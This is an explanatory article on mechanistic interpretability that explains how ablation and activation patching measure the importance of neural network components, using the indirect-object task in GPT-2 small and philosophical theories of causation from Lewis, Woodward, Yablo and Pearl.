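# Measuring the importance of neural network components, and what makes one a cause

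## What it means to intervene on part of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, so no engineer designs the resulting computation by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that computation is. One of their basic methods is to change the value of one part of the network while it runs and measure how much the output changes. They treat the size of that change as a sign of how much the part matters.

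A *component* is any part of a network whose value an experimenter can set separately, such as a single neuron or a whole layer. Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. To *intervene* on a component is to set its activation to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as before. Engineers use the results of interventions to decide which parts of a model to edit or delete, and researchers use them as evidence for claims about how a model produces its answers.

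### The network as a causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Written this way, the network is a structural causal model, the standard formal tool for reasoning about cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop these models. Their exogenous variables (here only X) get their values from outside the model, and their endogenous variables (here H₁, H₂ and Y) get their values from within it. Each endogenous variable has one equation, which gives its value from the values of its direct causes. The equations can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it.

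An intervention rewrites one of the equations and leaves the others alone. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a hard intervention as replacing a variable's function with a constant. Suppose a network computes a = 2x, then b = a + 1, then y = a + b. On the input x = 3, it gives a = 6, b = 7 and y = 13. If an experimenter sets a to 0, x stays at 3, but b and y both become 1. If the experimenter sets b to 0 instead, y becomes 6 but a stays at 6, because an intervention affects only the variables downstream of the one it sets.

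In most sciences, the causal model is uncertain. An economist has to guess which variables and equations belong in it, and can seldom rerun history to check. Researchers studying a neural network already have the equations. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes networks as *complete* causal graphs, because the graph fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. No unmeasured variable interferes. The input and the intervention together determine the result, at least in a network like Asiaee's with no randomness inside it.

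Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened had something been different, are unusually easy to answer for a neural network. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) sets out the normal procedure, which is to infer the values of the exogenous (outside) variables from observations and then apply the intervention. The paper calls a particular assignment of those values a *context*. For a language model, the context is just the prompt, which the experimenter typed in and so doesn't need to infer. The experimenter can also run the same prompt a thousand times, overwriting a different internal value each time, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

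The equations completely describe the network's own computation, from input to output, but they do not explain why training produced these weights or how the text in the prompt came to be written.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Most experiments in this field use transformers, the design behind current language models, and many use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

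The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, or list of numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running sum that passes through the whole model. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output back in. If x is the stream at some layer and y is the output of the attention heads there, the stream becomes x + y. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the internals of these models, calls the first step "reading" from the stream and the second "writing" to it, and most of the literature now uses these terms. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into a *logit*, or raw score, for each possible next token.

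An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. The other large component of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Because the heads in a layer run in parallel and the model sums their outputs, an experimenter can overwrite one head without changing the other eleven. The change does affect later layers, since they compute from the altered sum.

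### A task with one right name

Researchers need a behaviour to measure, and for several years the favourite has been *indirect object identification*, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the task from unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names so that scoring an answer takes one comparison.

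Their main measure is the *logit difference*, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. The exponential of a logit difference is the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so on a sentence with a difference of 3.56, the model would give "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

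That figure somewhat overstates how well the model does the task. The model's mean probability for the correct name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own set of IOI prompts, probably because it counted an answer as right only when the correct name was more likely than every other token. The logit difference excludes those other tokens by design. It measures only the choice between the two names, so a component that affects only whether the model produces a name at all may barely change it.

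### Ablation and the importance score

The bluntest intervention is *ablation*, which is meant to remove whatever a component contributes. An experimenter might set a head's output to zero, or to its average, or to something else (the choice turns out to matter a good deal). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the resulting importance score as

Δ = P(ablated model) − P(full model)

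where P is an expected loss, a number that grows as performance gets worse, averaged over inputs from the task. A large Δ means that the model does much worse without the component. Studies that use the logit difference instead reverse the sign, since there a higher number is better and an important component produces a drop.

A component's importance depends on what the loss is measured against. Li and Janson measure it against the full model's own predictions, so a head that reliably pushes the model towards wrong answers counts as important, because removing it changes the predictions. If P measures loss against the correct answers, which Li and Janson mention as a common alternative, the same head can get a negative score. Both choices are defensible. The first is suited to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes, and the second to finding what makes it good at the task.

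The reasoning behind ablation is much older than neural networks. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients or animals can no longer do after it is damaged. The textbook example is Paul Broca's work in the 1860s on patients who had lost their speech. In machine learning, a similar practice grew out of pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how this practice became a way to explain networks. Early studies of transformers used the weights an attention head gives each token to judge which tokens mattered. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions. The same year, Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, a Google language model, one at a time and found that most of them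 contributed very little.

The third ancestor is causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

### One patching run, step by step

Ablation removes everything a component carries, relevant or not. *Activation patching* is more selective because the experimenter replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another, carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that it concerns a particular landmark. Patching in activations from "The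 Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Activations from an Italian version of the sentence would change the language and keep the landmark.

On the IOI task a run goes as follows.

1. The experimenter picks two prompts. The clean one is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted one has the same template but three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in it, so it has no single right answer.
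2. The model runs on the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter saves the output of one head at the last token. Take head 9.9, which is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.
3. The model runs on the clean prompt. Layers 0 to 8 compute as usual. At layer 9 the experimenter discards what head 9.9 has just computed for the last token and puts the saved vector in its place.
4. Everything after that point, from the MLP of layer 9 to the final logits, computes from the altered residual stream.
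5. The experimenter takes the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" and compares it with the value from an undisturbed clean run.
6. The procedure repeats over many pairs of prompts, for an average, and then over the other heads.

Wang and colleagues used a refined version of this procedure that measures only the part of a head's effect on the output that does not pass through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply, but patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise, so these two heads normally push the output away from the right answer.

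One can also run the experiment the other way round and copy a clean activation into a corrupted run. Asiaee gives the usual way to express the result, as the share of the clean behaviour that comes back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 0.7 after the patch, the head has recovered 20% of the behaviour. Asiaee limits this ratio to between 0 and 1 so that his statistical guarantees apply. As a result, a head with a negative ratio, such as 10.7, would score 0, the same as a head that does nothing. He also insists that any such score is an average over inputs and interventions that the experimenter chose, and that a report should state both.

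### From single heads to circuits

Scores for single heads rank them, but researchers usually want to know how the heads connect. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that someone claims carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for IOI with 26 attention heads, most of which fall into three groups. The first group detects that a name has occurred twice. The second uses this information to steer attention away from the repeated name. The third, the *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), copies the remaining name to the output.

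To test a circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it and measures how well the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called the circuit's *faithfulness*. The IOI circuit alone had a mean logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. However, Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLPs running. The model could not do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer was ablated.

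Different circuits can also get high faithfulness scores on the same task. Wang and colleagues built a smaller, naive version of their circuit, leaving out the heads that lower the correct answer's logit and some backup heads that take over only when other heads are damaged. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The naive circuit is at least as good by faithfulness alone, so they needed further tests to argue for the larger one.

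### Known equations, disputed causes

Geiger and colleagues concede that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, since its vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But they object that such an account is no use to a human reader.

Intervening more often does not solve this by itself. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to all the neurons downstream, and so only reproduce the network's architecture. If "cause" means only that some change to the component would change the output, then nearly every component is a cause, and the word barely distinguishes between them. Researchers who name 26 heads out of 144 must be using a stricter definition, and they do not all use the same one.

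Li and Janson note that the field has no agreed best practice for ablation, and the choice of method changes the scores. When they scored the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI in several ways, the median component's score under their own method was about a ninth of its score under zeroing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects more troubling cases, including exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Two teams can agree on the prompt, every weight in GPT-2 small and every number the model computes, and still disagree about which heads caused it to answer "Mary".

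## Stating the causal claim

Part of that disagreement is about the word "caused", because two people can read the same ablation scores correctly and still mean different things by the word. Two modern philosophical accounts of causation come close to what interpretability researchers do. David Lewis defined causes by what would have happened without them, and James Woodward defined them by what would happen if someone intervened.

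### What would have happened otherwise

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built on David Hume's remark that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. He used possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have gone, to explain when such a statement is true. "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true when some world with neither c nor e is closer to the actual world than any world with e but without c. If c and e both happened and this statement is true, e counterfactually depends on c, which Lewis calls *causal dependence*.

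Lewis deliberately left "closer" partly vague, but he did say how to remove an event with the least departure from what really happened. History stays as it was until just before the event, a small violation of the laws of nature occurs there, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws. Overwriting head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is nearly the same procedure. Layers 0 to 8 compute what they computed before, the experimenter overrides one equation, and the later layers run normally. The experimenter doesn't have to judge which world is closest, because the alternative is a forward pass that anyone can run.

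Holding the past fixed also gives dependence a direction. A barometer reading depends on the air pressure, but if the reading had been higher, Lewis says, the barometer would have been wrong and the pressure the same. Some activations are like barometers in that they may track a fact about the prompt perfectly while no later component uses them, so overwriting them doesn't change the output. Lewis calls such a by-product of the real cause an *epiphenomenon*.

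### Chains of dependence

Lewis held that causation must be transitive, so that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Dependence isn't always transitive, so he did not equate it with causation. He defined a cause as anything connected to the effect by a *causal chain*, a sequence of events in which each depends on the one before.

Mueller illustrates the gap with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker lives. A three-variable network has the same structure:

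b = a,  y = 1 − max(0, a − b)

Here a is 1 if there is a boulder, b is 1 if the hiker ducks, and y is 1 if the hiker lives. With the boulder, a = 1, b = 1 and y = 1. Setting b to 0 gives y = 0, so survival depends on ducking. Ducking depends on the boulder, because b = a. But setting a to 0 also sets b to 0, and y is still 1. The boulder's importance score is therefore zero, even though a causal chain connects it to the hiker's survival.

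Lewis accepted the odd result. He later argued that if one side in a conflict makes a move that provokes a winning reply, that move is one of the causes of that side's defeat. He thought historians reason the same way when they trace a chain of events and conclude that the first caused the last.

Whether an interpretability researcher should follow him depends on the purpose. A researcher deciding what to delete from a model can ignore a component whose removal changes nothing, but may need that component to explain how the model gets its answer. Mueller expects dependence in neural networks to be non-transitive by default, since each component receives input from many others and information can bypass any one of them. His example comes from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had traced how it continues numbered lists and found a layer 3 *feature*, a direction in the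 activations with a recognisable meaning. This feature promotes the next item in a sequence, and nothing in their circuit led into it. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the final answer. He found a chain running from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The first search had missed these features because it required an effect on the final answer.

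### Causation as influence

Lewis (2000) revised the account in *Causation as Influence* because asking only whether the effect would still have occurred is too crude. In one example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. The soldiers obey the senior officer when orders conflict, so it seems clear that they advance because of the major. But they would still have advanced if either man had kept quiet, so dependence doesn't distinguish between the two.

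If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Lewis therefore said that C *influences* E if there is a substantial range of slightly or moderately altered versions of C, each of which would have led to a corresponding version of E, and those versions of E are not all the same. C causes E if a chain of influence runs from C to E.

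Zeroing a head tests only one alteration. An experimenter could test for influence by patching in the head's activation from a sentence about Alice, then Bob, then Charlie, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match each time. Zeroing a head can have little effect on the answer even when patching changes it every time, as with the major.

Influence comes in degrees. It depends on how many alterations matter, how far they are from the actual event, and how much they change the effect. Lewis himself noticed a problem with this. When someone throws a rock at a bottle, a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the rock's path, so the planet has some influence on how the bottle shatters. Lewis replied that we may ignore negligible differences, as we do when we call a box empty although it has dust in it. In a network, almost every component changes the logits at least slightly.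 As Mueller points out, researchers usually set an arbitrary threshold and keep the components above it. This turns continuous scores into a yes-or-no list of causes, which would be different if the threshold were different.

### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

Another family of theories defines causes as means of controlling their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a well-known 1993 version by Menzies and Price relied on the free action of an agent. Later philosophers replaced free action with a technical notion of intervention that does not require an agent.

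Woodward gave the most influential version in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. By this standard the boulder is a direct cause of the hiker's fate. If we hold b at 0, so that the hiker never ducks, changing a from 0 to 1 changes y from 1 to 0. Ablating a alone had no effect because b changed with it.

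Woodward's definition depends on what counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y. He gives four conditions, and we can check whether overwriting an activation meets each one.

1. *The intervention causes X to take its value.* Code that writes a vector into the place of a head's output does this.
2. *It works as a switch, so that X stops depending on its usual causes.* A full overwrite does this too. After it, the output of head 9.9 no longer depends on the prompt. Adding a *steering vector*, a fixed vector meant to push the model's behaviour in some direction, does not meet this condition, because the result still depends partly on what the component computed.
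3. *It affects Y only through X.* The overwrite changes nothing else, so it passes if X is the whole activation. It can fail if X is supposed to be one piece of information within the activation. An experimenter who wants to change only the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", but patches from an Italian sentence about the Louvre, changes the language as well.
4. *It is independent of other causes of Y that act by routes outside X.* Zeroing a head on every prompt passes. An experimenter who zeroes the head only where it is very active, and compares those prompts with untouched ones, breaks this condition, since the two groups of prompts differ in other ways that affect the output. Running every prompt both with and without the ablation fixes this.

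An overwrite is therefore a proper intervention on an activation, and a cleaner one than the interventions in most medical experiments. It is much less certain that it also intervenes on "the landmark" or "honesty".

Woodward's definition also requires that the intervention be possible. Given an equation that links two quantities, we can set either one on paper and solve for the other, even in the wrong causal direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, requiring a possible intervention rules out the wrong direction because, in reality, changing the effect would not change the cause. Activations meet this requirement because the experimenter can set any of them and see which others change.

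### One prompt or many

"Head 9.9 causes the model to name the indirect object" could be a claim about the model's general behaviour or about one answer. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, explain the difference with AlphaGo, a neural network that plays Go. One can ask whether a certain formation typically leads AlphaGo to invade, or which part of the board caused it to make a particular move. The second question is about an *actual cause*, and even a complete record of AlphaGo's parameters and internal states doesn't answer it without a definition of "actual cause". Several definitions exist, including a prominent one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, but Albantakis and colleagues judge that none works in every case.

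Lewis restricted his 1973 analysis to particular events, and he showed how slippery the general claims are. "Events of type C cause events of type E" can have at least three meanings. For head 9.9, they would be:

- On some prompt, the head's activity caused the right answer.
- Whenever the model gives the right answer, the head's activity caused it.
- Whenever the head is active, its activity causes the right answer.

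An average effect over a set of prompts establishes none of these, except that a non-zero average means the head made a difference on at least one prompt. An average of zero establishes even less. Suppose a head favours whichever name came first in the sentence and shifts the logit difference between the two names by 2. The rest of the model favours the right name by 3. On four prompts built from the same two names, the results would be:

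| Prompt | Right name | Logit difference, intact | Logit difference, head zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | 5 | 3 | −2 |

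The mean change is exactly zero, even though zeroing the head multiplies or divides the odds between the two names by about 7.4 (e²) on every prompt. Balancing the order of the names in the dataset, as a careful experimenter would, hides the head's effect because the increases and decreases cancel. The mean *absolute* change is 2 and would reveal the effect. Comparing the predictions with the full model's own, as in Li and Janson's work, would also reveal it.

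A non-zero average can also mislead, because very different heads can have the same average. A mean change of 2 might come from a change of 2 on every prompt, or from a change of 20 on one prompt in ten and no change on the rest.

Average effects are still worth measuring in their own right. Woodward (1997) chose to explain only regularities and population averages, to avoid well-known difficulties with backup causes and with several sufficient causes acting at once. An engineer needs an average to predict how a model will perform after an edit, but a researcher explaining why the model output "Mary" on one occasion has to examine that occasion.

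### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, often drawn as a ladder. He held that evidence from one level does not by itself answer questions on the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

Two variables are *associated* when knowing one helps predict the other. For example, the activations in some layer may predict whether the model will refuse. Researchers can test this by training a *probe*, a small classifier, on recorded activations. Formally, an activation h and an output y are associated if p(y | h), the probability of y given h, differs from p(y).

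*Intervention* concerns what happens when someone changes something, such as whether replacing the activation makes the model refuse more often. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome y after such a change as p(y | do(h)), where "do" means that someone set h rather than just observing it. Probing can't establish this effect, because the activation might correlate with refusal without causing it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy in extracting a property is not correlated with the property's importance to the model's task.

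*Counterfactual* questions are about one particular case. For example, if a user has tricked the model into complying with a harmful request, would a different activation on that prompt have made it refuse?

A drug trial shows how the last two levels differ. Suppose half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients, who would otherwise have stayed ill, and harm the other half, who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results would be the same in both cases. Because no patient can both take the drug and go without it at the same time, the trial alone cannot show whether the drug helped any particular person.

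Like the second drug, the head that favours the first name has an average effect of zero because its effects on different prompts cancel out. But here an experimenter can run the same prompt twice, once with the head and once without it.

### Are counterfactuals hard or easy?

Joshi and colleagues hold that ablation and patching support claims about interventions, and that many counterfactual claims in interpretability go beyond their evidence. They call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Two years earlier, Mueller, the paper's second author, had seemed to say the opposite, writing that in neural networks "counterfactuals are easy to obtain" because researchers have complete control over the computation.

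Some of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "counterfactual". Mueller (2024) uses it for any activation that a component would not naturally have on the given input, while Joshi and colleagues use it for the output that one particular run would have had under a different intervention. But Mueller's argument is good even under their stricter definition.

Joshi and colleagues follow Pearl's three-step procedure for a counterfactual. *Abduction* infers the outside factors behind what actually happened. *Action* makes the change. *Prediction* works out the consequences while keeping those outside factors fixed. They argue that patching performs only the action and lacks the structural model that the other two steps need.

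Their own example shows why this is too strong for activations. A model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it has on "The Colosseum is in". The network itself is the structural model that is supposedly missing, so an experimenter can carry out all three steps. For abduction, the outside factor is the prompt, which the experimenter already has. For action, the experimenter overwrites layer 5 with the Colosseum activations, and for prediction, runs the remaining layers.

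In this case the experimenter can predict the result without running the experiment. Every layer after the fifth computes only from the layer before it, so if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing all of layer 5's activations with those from the Colosseum prompt must produce the model's answer to that prompt.

If the program picks each word at random, the experimenter also has to save the random numbers, because they are outside factors too. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing logits, which the network computes before any draw. With the prompt and any random numbers fixed, the interventional and counterfactual questions about an activation have the same answer. Albantakis and colleagues likewise treat counterfactuals in a known network as alternative states of the system, which experiments or simulations can test. Patching always coincides with counterfactual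 reasoning for activations in a deterministic network, although *Position* lists as an open problem when the two coincide in transformers.

The situation is different when the counterfactual is about a concept. Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, are both 1 on every harmful request in a test set and both 0 on every harmless one. The model refuses exactly when u₂ is 1, and nothing later in the network uses u₁. Two researchers look at a request the model refused, and both ask what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless.

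One researcher labels u₁ "harmfulness" because it predicts harm perfectly. When she sets it to 0, the model still refuses. The other gives u₂ the same label, and when he sets it to 0, the model complies. Both reruns are exact. The researchers disagree because "had it represented the request as harmless" doesn't specify which number to change.

The second researcher has shown that u₂ controls refusal, but not that it represents harm. If every harmful request in the test set mentions a weapon, and no harmless one does, u₂ might represent weapons instead. Rerunning the same prompts cannot distinguish these possibilities, so he needs new ones, such as a harmless essay question about medieval swords. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which a method cannot recover separately if they always change together in the data.

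Both views can be right because they concern different claims. The effect of setting a given unit to a given value on a given prompt is easy to compute, as Mueller says. But to show that "the model would have complied if it hadn't recognised the request as harmful", a researcher must first establish which internal values amount to recognising harm, as Joshi and colleagues argue. They are also right that an average patching score doesn't settle what would have happened on one prompt, though in practice the researcher computed that average from single runs and can look them up.

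In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its method. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. This figure is rough, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the first round of labelling and the coding rules assigned verbs such as "encodes" to a level by convention. The rules also counted "the circuit" as counterfactual language where the evidence supports only "a circuit", although the paper elsewhere classes the step from "a" to "the" as a problem of uniqueness, not a confusion of levels. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to the field's immature terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

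### Four things a causal claim must name

A complete causal claim specifies a variable, a contrast, an outcome measure and a population of inputs. The statement that head 9.9 caused the model to answer "Mary" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it.

The *variable* is what the experimenter set, such as the output of head 9.9 at the last token. A claim about a concept also needs separate evidence that this variable carries the concept.

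The *contrast* is the pair of values being compared, usually the component's own activation and its replacement. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, describes difference-making theories as relying on a comparison with an appropriately chosen alternative. The claim "It mattered that the head took this value" is incomplete without "rather than zero" or "rather than its value on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie".

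The *outcome measure* specifies which quantity changed and in what sense. Removing the head that favours the first name has no effect on the mean logit difference, but the mean absolute change in the logit difference is large. Removing it also has no effect on accuracy, defined as how often the right name beats the wrong one, because the right name wins on all four prompts with or without the head.

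The *population of inputs* is the set of prompts that the claim covers. Wang and colleagues measured effects on sentences from 15 templates, so their averages apply to sentences like those and may not hold for newspaper text.

With all four specified, the claim about head 9.9 is that replacing the head's output at the last token with its value on a matching three-name sentence lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names, on average, over sentences from these 15 templates. For a claim about why the model answered "Mary" on one occasion, the population is that single prompt, and the number to report is the change in logit difference on that run.

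## Choosing the units that can be causes

Researchers choose the variable in a causal claim, and a different choice can give a different answer. Suppose that one head in a layer adds 3 to the logit difference and another head in the same layer subtracts 3. A researcher who ablates single heads correctly finds two important components, while one who ablates whole layers correctly finds that this layer has no effect, as long as later layers' outputs don't change in response.

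### What each kind of unit changes

The usual units differ in what an intervention changes and leaves unchanged at the point where it is applied. In every case, anything downstream may change.

| Unit | What the experimenter changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP | The layer's other neurons |
| Attention head | The whole vector that the head writes | The layer's other heads |
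| Layer | Everything the layer adds to the residual stream | The stream as it entered the layer |
| Direction or subspace | The part of an activation that lies along one or more directions | The part at right angles to them |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | The strength of one learned direction | The strengths of the other learned directions |
| Weight component | Part of a weight matrix, for every prompt and position | The rest of the weights |

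Neurons, heads and layers are easy to find because the network's design defines them. But training doesn't force each neuron to represent only one thing, so researchers also treat a layer's activation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and look for meaningful directions in that space. They remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation h by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, which is called *projecting out* the direction.

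A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Switching off one of its features differs from projecting out that feature's direction, because the listed directions can overlap. If a feature has strength 1 along d and another feature contributes 0.3 along d, switching off the first removes 1, while projecting out d removes 1.3. Joshi and colleagues add that training finds a sparse list that reconstructs the activations well, but does not rule out other lists that would do as well.

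Intervening on the weights is broader in another way, because it affects every prompt at once. Parameter decomposition, which splits trained weights into simpler parts, has its own definition of causal importance for those parts.

Larger units make some causal questions easier. Mueller points out that all the information leaving a layer passes through the residual stream, so chains of dependence through the entire stream are transitive. However, as in the Colosseum example, patching the whole stream only reproduces the other prompt's answer, so we learn little about how the model computed it.

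### A feature spread over 100 neurons

Suppose a network spreads one feature, such as "this noun is plural", equally over 100 neurons. Each neuron is at 1 when the feature is present and at 0 when it is absent, and the next layer computes their average. When the feature is present, zeroing any one neuron lowers the average from 1 to 0.99. Each neuron therefore has an importance score of 1%, and a researcher who keeps only components above 5% discards all 100.

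The neurons share the direction d, a vector of length 1 with 0.1 in all 100 places. When the feature is present, h·d is 10, so projecting out d subtracts 10 × 0.1 = 1 from every neuron. This lowers their average to 0 and removes the whole signal.

Zeroing all 100 neurons would also remove the signal, but it would destroy anything else they carry. Suppose a second feature adds 0.5 to the first 50 neurons and subtracts 0.5 from the others. When both features are present, the first 50 neurons are at 1.5 and the others are at 0.5. Projecting out d leaves them at 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the first feature and leaves the second intact.

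A neuron is a direction, the one along its own axis. In this 100-dimensional space, projecting out a random direction removes 1% of the first feature's signal on average, the same as zeroing one neuron.

The scores for single neurons can be even more misleading if the next layer responds only when the average is above 0.5. When only the first feature is present, zeroing 49 of the 100 neurons has no effect, but zeroing a 50th switches the response off. Each neuron therefore scores zero on its own, although the 100 neurons together account for the whole response.

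Real networks show similar patterns. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied small image classifiers and noted that removing one neuron often has a negligible effect, while removing many often does more harm than the sum of their individual effects. They therefore ranked the neurons and removed them cumulatively. In networks with the common ReLU activation function, neurons that were more selective for one class tended to matter more than others in the same layer. This tendency disappeared when they ranked the neurons of all layers together.

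### Units that barely matter and a direction that does

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared the two kinds of intervention in a language model with unusually readable units. The model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and it learned from web text. Three quarters of the parameter budget of each feed-forward layer (the MLP) goes to ordinary neurons. The rest goes to units that compute

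A · B  and  A · (1 − B)

where A and B are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the layer's input. The first product is high when A and B are both high, and the second when A is high and B is low, so they work like "A and B" and "A and not B".

One such unit in the first layer separates function words from content words. Its A value is high mostly on common tokens such as "the" and the comma, but also on some content words such as "Nintendo", and its B value distinguishes the two groups. Oskin removed the unit's output in one test and flipped its B value in another. Each change altered the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The nat is a unit of loss, and a rise of 0.001 nats means the probability of the correct token has fallen by about 0.1%.

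Oskin then projected the function/content direction out of the first layer's output, which removes it from every unit that contributes to it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction of equal norm, and the increase was concentrated at function words by a factor of 1.6. Projecting out a direction that marks sentence boundaries raised the loss 228 times as much as a random direction did, with a concentration factor of 4.2.

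Oskin concludes that the unit's activity is good evidence that the model is using the feature, although the model doesn't need that particular unit. The results support this, but the size of the direction's effect is unclear because Oskin reports it only as a ratio, and 148 times a very small loss may still be small. The experiment also covers only one training run of one small model with an unusual design.

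The layers of this model show the same pattern in absolute terms. Oskin deleted the output weights of the logic-like units in one layer at a time, and the resulting increases in loss totaled about 3.5 nats, with 2.23 from the first layer. Deleting them in all layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats. Deleting the output weights of an equal number of ordinary neurons raised it by 4.63 nats, so most of the effect was not specific to the logic-like units.

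Oskin advises researchers to ablate directions rather than units when a network is redundant, because unit scores understate importance. This is sound advice for measuring the size of effects, but it makes the search much harder to control. Each feed-forward layer in this model has 3,072 hidden units, while the space it writes to contains infinitely many directions.

### Neither too much detail nor too little

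Philosophers face a similar problem, called the problem of variable choice, when deciding which variables to put into a causal model. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a poor variable. It adds together a kind that raises the risk of heart disease and a kind associated with lower risk, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. A layer's overall contribution is a poor variable for the same reason when the layer's attention heads push the output in opposite directions.

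A variable can also be too detailed. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, it would be odd to say that the triangle's being *scarlet* caused the peck, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo argued that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what made the difference and nothing more. Woodward later put the requirement in terms of interventions. A description of the cause should show which changes to the cause would change the effect, and should not distinguish between values that have the same effect.

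By this standard, the full list of 100 activations is too detailed, like "scarlet", because many different lists have the same average and therefore the same effect. A single neuron leaves out the other 99 activations that determine the average. The position along d is proportional, because the next layer's average changes when, and only when, that position changes.

The direction is the proportional cause here only because the next layer uses the average. If the next layer used neuron 17 alone, neuron 17 would be the proportional cause. If the next layer responded only to whether the average was above 0.5, the exact position along d would be too much detail, and the proportional cause would be "the average is above 0.5".

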